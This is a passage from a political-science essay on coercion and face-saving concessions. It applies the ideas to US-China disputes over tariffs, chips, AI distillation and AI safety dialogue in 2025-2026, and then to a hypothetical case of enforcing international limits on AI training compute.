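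A leak can also leave the leader worse off than an open concession would have, because he has deceived his public as well as given way. Take the earlier target, which would lose 6 by meeting a demand and 10 by refusing. It refuses because yielding openly would add another 5 to its loss. Suppose it can instead yield in secret at no extra loss, but exposure would add 8. It should then yield if the chance of exposure is below 50%. A leader who expects to leave office soon might accept a higher chance, because the public may no longer be able to punish him when the secret comes out, as happened with Kennedy.

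The coercer must also keep the secret. Once the target has complied, the coercer can demand another concession by threatening to reveal the first. This gave Robert Kennedy a good reason not to keep a letter that set out the deal. The Americans warned that disclosure would cancel the offer, but that gave Moscow a reason to stay silent only until the missiles left Turkey. After that, the Americans had to rely on Soviet discretion.

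Some coercers need a concession to be public. A leader may need a visible victory to satisfy voters, or may want to discourage other states from doing what the target did. Sometimes the demand is for a public act, such as retracting a statement, which a government can hardly do in secret. Beijing's pressure on Japan in late 2025, for example, was meant to make Prime Minister Takaichi retreat from her remarks on Taiwan. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo’s resolve* attributes Japan's refusal partly to the fact that backing down would have done far more damage to its alliances, its international reputation and Takaichi's standing at home than the pressure did to its economy. Japanese officials did not apologise or recast the remarks, and said that planning for a crisis over Taiwan was consistent with Japan's constitution.

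Hiding a concession from onlookers protects the target's reputation with them, whereas an open concession generally does not, even if the target has an excuse that people at home accept. But the coercer gets no credit for a concession that stays secret. When Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of capitulating over Cuba, he could not answer by citing the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey.

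## Demands on the United States and China over AI and its supplies, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China put economic pressure on each other over tariffs, rare-earth metals, chips and AI models, so each was both a coercer and a target. Neither was trying to enforce an agreement about AI. Evidence of their motives is thin because neither government has published its internal discussions, and both wrote their public statements partly for audiences at home. Those statements are better evidence of how a government presented a concession than of why it made one.

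### The tariff ultimatum of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20% he had already imposed that year over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid often made from Chinese ingredients. Two days later China announced a 34% tariff on American goods and began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals. Manufacturers need rare earths for the magnets in motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

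On 7 April Trump told China to withdraw its 34% tariff by the next day, or he would add another 50% and cancel all talks. Anyone would be able to see whether China had complied. China's commerce ministry called the threat "a mistake on top of a mistake" and said China would "fight to the end". By 11 April the American tariff had reached 145% and the Chinese one 125%. China then said it would ignore further increases, because American goods could no longer sell in China at those rates.

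The refusal fits the view that visible submission is humiliating, since everyone would have seen a withdrawal within a day as submission. It also fits the fear of further demands, because Trump had already raised tariffs on China three times that year.

But China might have refused without either fear. L includes only the harm that compliance would prevent, so it excludes the harm from the existing 54% tariff, which Trump did not offer to lift. Suppose that tariff was enough to stop 60% of China's sales to the United States, and a 104% tariff would stop 80%. Refusing the ultimatum would then put only another 20% of the original sales at risk. American importers would also bear part of the harm, which gave China reason to doubt that Trump would keep the tariffs for long.

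In May the two governments met in Geneva, and each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, partly on a 90-day trial. That left the American tariff at 30% and the Chinese one at 10%. Of the 34% tariff that Trump had told China to withdraw, only 10 points remained. China had done most of what the ultimatum demanded, five weeks late, and could describe this as its side of an equal exchange. This suggests that the form of the demand mattered. However, China also got much more in May than Trump had offered in April, so the form was not the only thing that had changed.

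### The truce of autumn 2025

The dispute turned to technology in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. It would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

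The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. China's commerce ministry replied that China did not want a tariff war but was not afraid of one. This time both sides also offered some reassurance. The ministry said that China's own export controls were not a ban and that it would approve legitimate applications for civilian use. Trump wrote that everything would be fine and that Xi Jinping, China's president, had just had a bad moment.

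Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. Most of it consisted of matching steps.

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspends the rule on half-owned companies for a year | Suspends the export controls of 9 October for a year |
| Suspends port fees on Chinese ships for a year | Suspends port fees on American ships for a year |
| Keeps 24 points of its tariff suspended for another year | Keeps 24 points of its tariff suspended for another year |
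| Halves the fentanyl tariff to 10% | Restricts fentanyl ingredients and drops extra tariffs on American farm goods |

China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

Each government could tell its public that the other had given way. Trump rated the meeting 12 out of 10. The White House announced that China would issue general export licences that in practice removed older controls on rare earths and other minerals. China's commerce ministry described the suspension of its October controls as matching the American suspension, and did not say it was giving up the licensing system it had introduced in April.

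It is unclear who coerced whom. If the October rare-earth controls were new Chinese aggression, Trump's tariff threat made China retreat within three weeks. If they were a response to the American rule on half-owned companies, China forced the United States to suspend a technology restriction. Each government saw its own measure as defending the status quo, as both had over Taiwan in the 1950s. On either reading, a major power gave something up under a public threat, which counts against the idea that visible pressure makes concessions impossible.

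Pairing the concessions probably made them easier, but the case cannot show by how much, because an exchange both gives each side something in return and makes conceding look less like submission. Suppose dropping the rule on half-owned companies would mean a loss of 4 for the United States, and dropping it under threat, with nothing in return, would add 5 in humiliation, trouble at home and further demands. If continued rare-earth controls would do 8 of harm, the United States would refuse, because conceding would mean a loss of 9. Now suppose China also buys soybeans worth 3 to the United States, and the appearance of an exchange reduces the added loss from 5 to 3. The total loss from conceding falls to 4. The soybeans alone would have reduced it to 6 and the appearance alone to 7, so either would have been enough to make conceding the better choice.

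The sceptics can therefore explain the truce without k. China could stop American factories by withholding rare earths, so L was high, and the United States gave up little by suspending a month-old rule for one year.

The fear of further demands helps explain why the two sides chose suspensions. Each kept the legal power to restore its controls, so neither would be much weaker in the next dispute. In Fearon's model of concessions that shift bargaining power, keeping that power makes yielding safer. But suspensions also make the other side's promise less reassuring, because it can restore the pressure as easily as it lifted it.

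### How the truce has fared

The truce was due to expire in November 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to extend it by two months. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), he said China was meeting its soybean target but was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

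The new expiry date is 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments have also set up a Board of Trade to recommend lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. In a video call on 6 November, American officials again pressed China on its earlier pledges, and China objected to American trade measures, according to *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (EconoTimes, 2026).

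Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing any tariff cuts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce now depend on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The truce has not ended the pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese official who feared further demands could cite this as proof. But the United States had been tightening chip controls since 2022 and might have taken this step without the truce. American complaints about soybeans and rare earths concern what China had already promised, so they are not new demands either.

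Short extensions may make both sides more cautious about large concessions. A government that expects to bargain again in two months has reason to keep its leverage. Slow rare-earth deliveries would be consistent with that motive, but a slow licensing office would cause the same delays.

The chip restrictions also illustrate Womack's point that targets look for alternatives. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese customers were ordering few of them while the country tried to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese firms are turning down chips they could buy, a threat to withhold those chips is weaker.

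### Nexperia

In a smaller dispute in late 2025, a government retreated under pressure and called the retreat something else. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that its technology and production would move to China. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

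On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned that they would run short. After the Busan truce, China began to exempt civilian shipments from the ban. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. He described the talks with the Chinese authorities as constructive and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

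Karremans's talk of goodwill probably fooled few people who had followed the dispute, but the timing helped the Dutch government. Because China had eased the ban first, he could present his decision as a response. He had also suspended the order without repealing the law or saying that he had been wrong to use it. If he had given way in mid-October, with the ban fully in force, it would have been harder to call the decision goodwill.

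The case fits the view that a face-saving route lowers k, but it fits the sceptics' view equally well, because the threatened harm to European carmakers was large and the order was worth little once the supply of chips had stopped. China called the suspension a first step in the right direction and asked for more, since the court's decision still kept Wingtech from controlling the company. China had wanted Wingtech back in charge from the start, so the request for more does not show that the Dutch concession created a new demand. The court also limited what the Dutch government could be expected to concede, because a minister cannot overturn a ruling.

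### The threat of sanctions over distillation

In July 2026 senior American officials threatened to investigate and punish Chinese AI companies for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can reproduce some of a leading model's abilities at much lower cost. Xinhua's *Китай призвал США прекратить угрожать санкциями китайским ИИ-компаниям* (2026) describes the officials as planning investigations and possible sanctions over the theft of American intellectual property.

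The implied demand was that Chinese companies stop distilling American models. Neither Xinhua nor China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) mentions a deadline or any way for a company to prove that it had stopped. The threat was therefore much vaguer than Trump's tariff ultimatum, and closer to a warning of possible punishment.

China's commerce ministry answered on 27 July, calling the American approach "AI hegemony" and saying the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading American ones, and that some were already among the best in the world. It added that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry said China would take "all necessary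 measures" against actions that substantially harmed its interests, and asked for more dialogue on AI.

The ministry did not say what those measures would be or how much harm would trigger them. Snyder and Borghard found this kind of vagueness in most crises, and it let China do little later without breaking its word.

The denial also left a way to comply, because a company that says it never distilled American models can stop without announcing it. Outsiders can see little of what goes into a company's training data, so they may not notice the change. But a company that really did stop would also have trouble proving it to the United States, so it would have little reason to expect the threat to go away.

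Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that on 21 October the ministry protested against a US order that federal civilian agencies stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, and against recent US sanctions on Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua does not name the sanctioned companies or say that they were accused of distillation, so these may not be the sanctions that officials had threatened in July.

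If they were, the threat failed by Sechser's rule, because the coercer had to carry it out. No Chinese company is publicly known to have changed its conduct. The ministry's October statement credited the companies' progress to long investment in research and conceded nothing about their methods. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a company that had quietly stopped would have had no reason to announce it.

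The ministry treated an accusation about training data as a claim that only Americans could innovate. This language fits the view that pressure offends a state's sense of status, but a government protecting a profitable practice, or one whose companies were innocent, would also have good reason to use it.

Pauly's explanation also fits, because an AI company in China faced American limits on chips whether or not it stopped distillation, and the October order excluded Chinese AI from federal agencies on grounds of national security. Suppose a company expects 10 units of harm from American measures, including 6 from chip limits and lost government customers. Stopping distillation could prevent at most the other 4. If distillation is worth 5 units to the company, it will continue, even if it believes every threat and does not care how stopping would look.

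The dispute also differs from most cases of coercion because the government and the companies would lose different things by complying. The companies would lose a cheap source of training data, while the government would lose face if it ordered them to stop. The ministry might never have needed to respond if each company could have met the demand on its own, under its contract with an American developer. But American officials threatened Chinese companies as a group, so the ministry had to defend them.

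### The September 2026 summit

Between the July threat and the October sanctions, the two governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept.

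Within a week, at the end of Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published almost the same three sentences in separate statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
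| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text and the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both use "AI". Trump could claim that Xi had adopted his term, while Xi's government did not have to use it in public. Each country also put itself first in its own version of the dialogue's name.

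The equal terms let the United States avoid any limit on its own companies. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he would like to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and an agreement to exchange views gave him little to object to.

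China did not have to admit that its companies had distilled American models, accept inspections or say that its models were less safe than American ones. It was also treated as an equal, which it often asks for. The United States had proposed the channel, but the final texts omit this, so neither government seemed to be granting the other's request.

The agreement was also vague. Berkowitz and Stan both note that it does not say what counts as an incident. A government that failed to report something could therefore deny that it had broken a promise. The vagueness may have been deliberate, but a lack of time is a simpler explanation. Someone on the Chinese negotiating side gave that reason, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two governments planned to discuss specifics in November.

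Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the United States and China first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model. It suggested they then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. It also wanted other countries to have a say, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. Any of these steps would require more of both sides than the September texts did.

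The summit is therefore weak evidence about resistance to demands. Bessent made a proposal with no known threat behind it, so L was zero, and each government agreed because it expected to gain from the channel. Equal wording kept k close to zero, so even a small gain was enough. But the governments agreed to so little that they might have accepted less careful wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

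The contrast with the distillation dispute is still informative because both cases involved the same two governments, concerned AI, and fell within three months. China rejected a public accusation aimed only at its companies but accepted a proposal that bound both sides equally. In October, while protesting against the sanctions, its commerce ministry even urged Washington to make good use of the new dialogue. The comparison is less conclusive because yielding to the distillation threat would also have required China's companies to give up something useful, which the September proposal did not.

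### What happened in November

Bessent had raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting. On 10 November he said that it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a session. Neither Bessent's reported remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting mentions one. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the website of a Chinese business magazine, still described the next round as set for November.

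The main result Bessent reported was an agreement between Trump and Xi that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip. It seems to go further than a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

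The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper report based on Reuters.

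Beijing may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described and seen no need to publish it, since the principle of keeping AI under human control could cover military decisions. Or Xi may have agreed only to that general principle, and Bessent may have made it sound more specific. Unless the two governments publish a joint text, Bessent can keep presenting the agreement as an American success, and Beijing has made no specific public promise about its armed forces that it could be accused of breaking.

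## How a demand on a major AI power could leave room to comply

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how large an AI model its companies may train, so no government has had to enforce such a limit. Suppose, though, that the two countries and several others have banned training runs above a certain amount of computing. One of the two countries (the target) is home to a company that trained a model with five times the permitted amount and is now using it. The other country (the coercer) learns this from one of the company's employees and from the electricity the company's data centre consumes. It wants the target to end the model's use and admit inspectors.

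*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. It would limit AI training runs to 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

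Nobody has tried the methods below in a dispute over limits on AI, so the predictions about the invented case are inferences from other kinds of dispute. The numbers in that case are illustrative.

### An ultimatum or a confidential notice

The coercer could announce on television that the target has cheated. It could give the target a week to shut down the model and open the data centre, or lose supplies that its AI industry needs.

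Or it could send the target its evidence confidentially, with the same threat, and ask it to pause the model at once. A month later, all the parties would adopt a common rule requiring each of them to retire any model trained above the limit and open the sites where it trains its largest models. The target would comply with the rule on the same day as everyone else.

| | Public ultimatum | Confidential notice, then a common rule |
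|---|---|---|
| Loss of the model, and of secrets that inspectors see (x) | 5 | 5 |
| Humiliation (h) | 3 | 1 |
| Punishment at home (a) | 3 | 1 |
| Losses to further demands (f) | 3 | 2 |
| Total loss from complying | 14 | 9 |
| Expected loss from refusing (L) | 12 | 10 |
| Decision | Refuses | Complies |

The ultimatum is humiliating partly because it publicly accuses the target of breaking its word. The confidential notice does not reduce h or a to zero, because officials and the company's managers would still know why the model had to go. L is slightly lower with the notice because the coercer can drop a private threat more easily, as in Kurizaki's model.

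The fear of further demands, f, falls least. Suppose f is 3 under the ultimatum because the target expects to lose 1 when the coercer learns how ready it is to yield, 1 when other states learn this too, and 1 from being weaker without the model. Secrecy removes only the loss from what other states learn.

The common rule would fool few people if only the target had a model to retire. It works better if the coercer also has to do something it would rather avoid, such as opening its largest data centres to inspection. The coercer may think this unfair, since it kept to the limit.

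Under the draft agreement's procedure for such a notice, a government with a concern informs the other government, the head of the agreement's technical body and its Executive Council. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the Council can have the technical body hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. Without such an agreement, the United States and China could use the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, if they decided that breaking a limit counts as an incident.

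### Giving the target a reason of its own

A state that has decided to comply with a demand still has to explain the decision to its public, its officials and other governments. The table compares six ways to help it do so.

| Route | What the target could say | Likely benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal steps | Both sides are making concessions | Lowers h and a, and also f if both sides give up similar strength | May reward a violation |
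| Finding by a technical body | It is following a procedure it accepted earlier | Lowers h and a | A major power may be able to block the finding |
| Domestic safety review or law | It is enforcing its own standards | Lowers h and a | The review may be slow or may clear the model |
| Confidential inspection | Nothing, or that the visit was routine | Lowers h and a while the secret lasts | The coercer may learn other secrets |
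| Demand for a result | It chose its own policy | Lowers h | Both sides may dispute whether it has done enough |
| Threat tied to the violation | The dispute concerns only one model | Lowers f | The coercer has less to threaten |

In the draft agreement, a technical body tracks AI chips, reviews training runs and collects evidence of violations. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, oversees this body. The Council must be unanimous to order a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

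This veto is a serious weakness if the target is determined to hide the model. But it would help a target willing to comply, because no inspection could happen without its vote. The target could say it had approved the visit under a procedure it had helped to write. It would also see the evidence first, since the technical body must give both countries everything it receives. That would help it judge whether denial was pointless, but might also help it hide the model before inspectors arrived.

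The United States might find it harder to accept a finding from an international body than a deal with China. The White House science adviser has already ruled out global governance of AI, and Stan reports that the United States asked the G20 not to govern it.

A government could avoid this problem by finding the violation itself. Under the draft, a country that discovers an excessive training run "through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise" must report it and halt it. The words "or otherwise" seem to cover a tip from a rival. After receiving the confidential notice, the government could investigate the company, report the violation and blame the company's managers. It would then be enforcing the agreement and would not seem to have broken it.

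Another clause makes such a confession harder. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which its preamble describes as a danger to everyone alive. A government that reported a careless company would be admitting to an attempt to build superintelligence. An exemption for violations reported within a few days of a notice would help. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that even libraries and tax offices offer forgiveness when they try to recover overdue books and unpaid taxes.

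National law could give the target another reason to retire the model. China, for example, announced plans for AI legislation in November 2026. If it were the target, its regulators could suspend the model under the new law. Quek and Johnston's survey suggests that the Chinese public would prefer a reason based on China's own interests to one based on foreign threats. The plans would also make a better excuse than a law passed after the demand, because China announced them before any such dispute.

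They are still only plans, and the law might not cover the amount of computing used in training. A genuine review could also conclude that the model is safe. If the regulators are certain to find it unsafe, people may suspect that the decision was made abroad. American regulators could provide a similar excuse, but a company might challenge their order in court.

A safety review would probably take longer than the five days the draft allows for an explanation. Schelling suggested that when compliance takes time, a coercer can accept a pledge or hostage and then relieve the pressure. Inspectors could seal the servers that hold the model while the target's regulators finish their work. The coercer would have some protection against delay, and the target could still present the final decision as its own.

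Reciprocal steps would take less time to arrange. The coercer might admit inspectors to one of its own data centres in the same week as the target does, which would make the two visits look like a joint exercise. The American and Chinese governments are familiar with matching concessions from their 2025 truce, but that truce did not involve a proven violation. If the coercer offered the target something valuable for retiring an illegal model, other countries might conclude that they could win concessions by breaking the limit.

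The coercer could also demand a result and let the target choose how to achieve it. For example, it could ask that by 1 March no data centre in the country run a model trained above the limit. The target might delete the model, lock it away or replace it with a smaller one. A demand that the target's AI be "safe" would leave the target even more freedom, but compliance would be almost impossible to judge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow after training. A coercer should therefore choose a result that inspectors can measure, such as how the target uses its chips.

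### A threat tied to the violation

Schelling called the link between a coercer's threat and its demand "connectedness." He asked why Kennedy had not blockaded Vladivostok, a Soviet port on the Pacific, to get the missiles out of Cuba. Part of the answer was habit and a sense of what seemed reasonable. But a blockade of Cuba also made clear what would end the pressure, while a blockade of Vladivostok could have been used to back any number of demands.

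In the invented case, a connected threat would be to stop supplying chips, spare parts and software to the data centre that trained the model until inspectors confirmed that the model was out of use. A tariff on all the target's exports might do more harm, but the coercer could keep it in place to get concessions on farm goods or minerals. A narrow threat therefore lowers f, though it may also lower L.

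Withholding supplies is also less provocative than an attack. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, their leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, and they did. Schelling called this pressure "nonhostile" and therefore safe to use.

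Schelling's ideal threat would stop automatically when the target complied. AI chips might allow something close to this. Scher and colleagues mention chips with built-in locks that would let them keep working only while several countries approved. They suggest using the locks to deter countries from leaving the agreement, but the same locks could stop the chips at one data centre until inspectors cleared it. A target would have good reason to fear the locks, since a coercer that could switch off its chips over one violation could do so over anything else. Letting the technical body control the locks would reduce that fear only if the coercer could not overrule it.

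In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that could give it dominance, by means ranging from covertly damaging a training run to physically attacking a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It is the most discussed threat in this field, and it is closely connected to what it is meant to prevent, since the sabotage would target the project itself. They describe MAIM as deterrence, but they also argue that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, which is a compellent demand.

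Such a threat can give the target little reason to comply if it would destroy the same thing the target is asked to give up. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that halting an AI project would hurt a state about as much as having a rival sabotage it, because the state loses the project either way. Suppose the project is worth 10 and the target sees a 70% chance that sabotage would end it. The expected loss from refusing, L, is then 7 and the loss from complying, x, is 10, so the target refuses even if complying brings no humiliation, punishment or further demands.

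A smaller demand could avoid this problem. In the invented case, the target would lose one model but keep the data centre. If the model is worth 5 and the whole site is worth 10, and sabotage would have a 70% chance of destroying the site, then x is 5 and L is 7. The target would then comply as long as k was no more than 2. A coercer that threatens only the AI project therefore has to ask for clearly less than the whole project and keep any added humiliation small.

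Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival does not halt. It could steer the rival away from the most dangerous methods, and protecting the project would use up money that could have funded research. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but it does not show that the rival would admit inspectors.

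MIRI found the argument about inspections circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but to get them it must first threaten to punish the rival for a violation it cannot observe. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to the AI project, but states have reason to resist that sort of blackmail. Such a threat would also be unconnected to the violation and would risk a wider conflict.

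A limit on computing agreed in advance would help with both problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a line backed by threats of sabotage should be easy to monitor, clearly communicated and related to the unwanted action. Such a limit meets these conditions better than a vague ban on seeking dominance. It would also help settle who is defending the status quo. Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. A state that had signed the agreement would find it harder to call enforcement aggression.

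Sabotage may also become harder to carry out discreetly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A target can keep quiet about a failed training run, but it could hardly hide a missile strike or comply after one without appearing to surrender.

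The draft agreement tries to prevent this reaction by committing its members not to regard measured "Protective Actions" as provocative. It allows these actions, including cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, against countries that appear to be building superintelligence. The survey experiments on provocation give little reason to expect that a treaty clause would calm people after a deadly attack.

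### What inspectors need to see

The target can hide its compliance from the public but not from the coercer, which will not lift its threat until it has proof. Under the draft agreement, both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement. But they report to the Executive Council, which includes both the United States and China. Confidentiality therefore keeps the inspectors' reports from the target's public and from smaller states, but not from its main rival.

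The inspection itself may be conspicuous. The target must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would be hard to pass off as routine at a secret data centre, but easier at a large declared one, where the draft already gives inspectors continuous access. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and one more would attract less attention if both major powers regularly received several.

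Less intrusive inspections are easier to hide but provide weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose the coercer thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is still secretly using the model. A thorough inspection would detect the model 90% of the time if it were in use, so finding nothing would lower the coercer's estimate to about 9%. A brief, discreet visit might detect it only 50% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 33%. If the coercer will not lift its threat while the estimate is above 20%, the discreet visit spares the target embarrassment but leaves the threat in place.

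Proving that a model is no longer in use is especially hard, because the target can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The draft bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites, mainly to prevent large training runs. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so a hidden copy might go undetected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of dangerous models would require more invasive measures than controlling training. A coercer is therefore better off sending its notice before the training run ends, if it learns of the run in time.

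Better technology might let inspectors verify more while revealing less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report whether it complied without disclosing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja described later work on such methods as early but promising. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about checking chips remotely and expect inspectors to need physical access at first. Both sides would also have to trust the inspecting system. MIRI warned that any transparency won by threats would need the utmost scrutiny, since a country that admits inspectors under pressure has a motive to stage what they see.

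Secrecy also depends on how many people already know about the model. A company can quietly retire one used only for its own research, but millions of customers would notice if a popular product disappeared. The target would then need a public explanation, such as a safety review. Employees may also talk. The draft encourages them to report violations, cancels any contract that forbids reporting, and promises asylum to those who do report. These protections make violations easier to detect, but they also make it harder to keep a settlement secret.

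### Limits on later demands

A target that saves face can still lose capabilities and secrets by complying. The model might have helped it write software, design weapons or defend its networks. Inspectors may also learn where its most important data centres are and how it protects them, which a coercer could use to plan sabotage. The target therefore faces the problem Fearon described, in which a concession weakens a state in its next dispute.

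In the earlier example, the target would lose 9 by complying with the confidential notice and 10 by refusing, and only 1 of the 9 came from being weaker afterwards. Suppose the coercer also wants the target to give up some of its chips, which the draft lists as a possible penalty. If that raises the loss from being weaker to 3, complying means a total loss of 11, before counting the value of the chips themselves, and the target refuses even though the notice is confidential.

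If both sides gave up chips in proportion, their relative strength would stay the same. Suppose the target has 40 units of computing power and the coercer 60. If only the target gives up 10, its share falls from 40% to 33%. If the coercer also switches off 15, the target's share stays at 40%. The coercer may refuse to give up anything for a violation it did not commit, in which case it would do better to demand only the model, not the chips.

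Storing the model instead of destroying it would also make the target's loss less permanent. Inspectors could lock the model away in a third country, and the target could reclaim it if the coercer broke its promises. Both governments could similarly reverse the suspensions in the 2025 truce. But storage would leave the coercer less secure than destruction would, because the target could restart the model during a crisis.

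The demand should state when it ends. Under the draft, a country that takes a Protective Action must publicly name the activities and assets it is targeting, state the conditions for stopping and commit to stop when they are met. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The draft has no such requirement for the milder penalties that the Council can impose, such as extra monitoring or the surrender of chips. A major AI power is most likely to face these milder penalties, so the rule would be more useful there. The coercer could state the end conditions in the confidential notice, for example by promising to resume supplies and close the case after two clean inspections.

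The coercer cannot honestly promise that it will never ask for more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years. The limit would have to fall too, unless the agreement's ban on certain research slowed progress. The coercer can more credibly promise that any stricter limit will bind both sides and need both sides' consent, as the draft agreement provides. The head of the technical body can change a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but either the United States or China can veto a longer change.

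This veto applies only to demands made under the agreement. A coercer could still use tariffs or export controls to back other demands. The target could not easily escape by leaving the agreement. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. These rules make the agreement stronger but give a country more reason to worry about what its rival may demand later.

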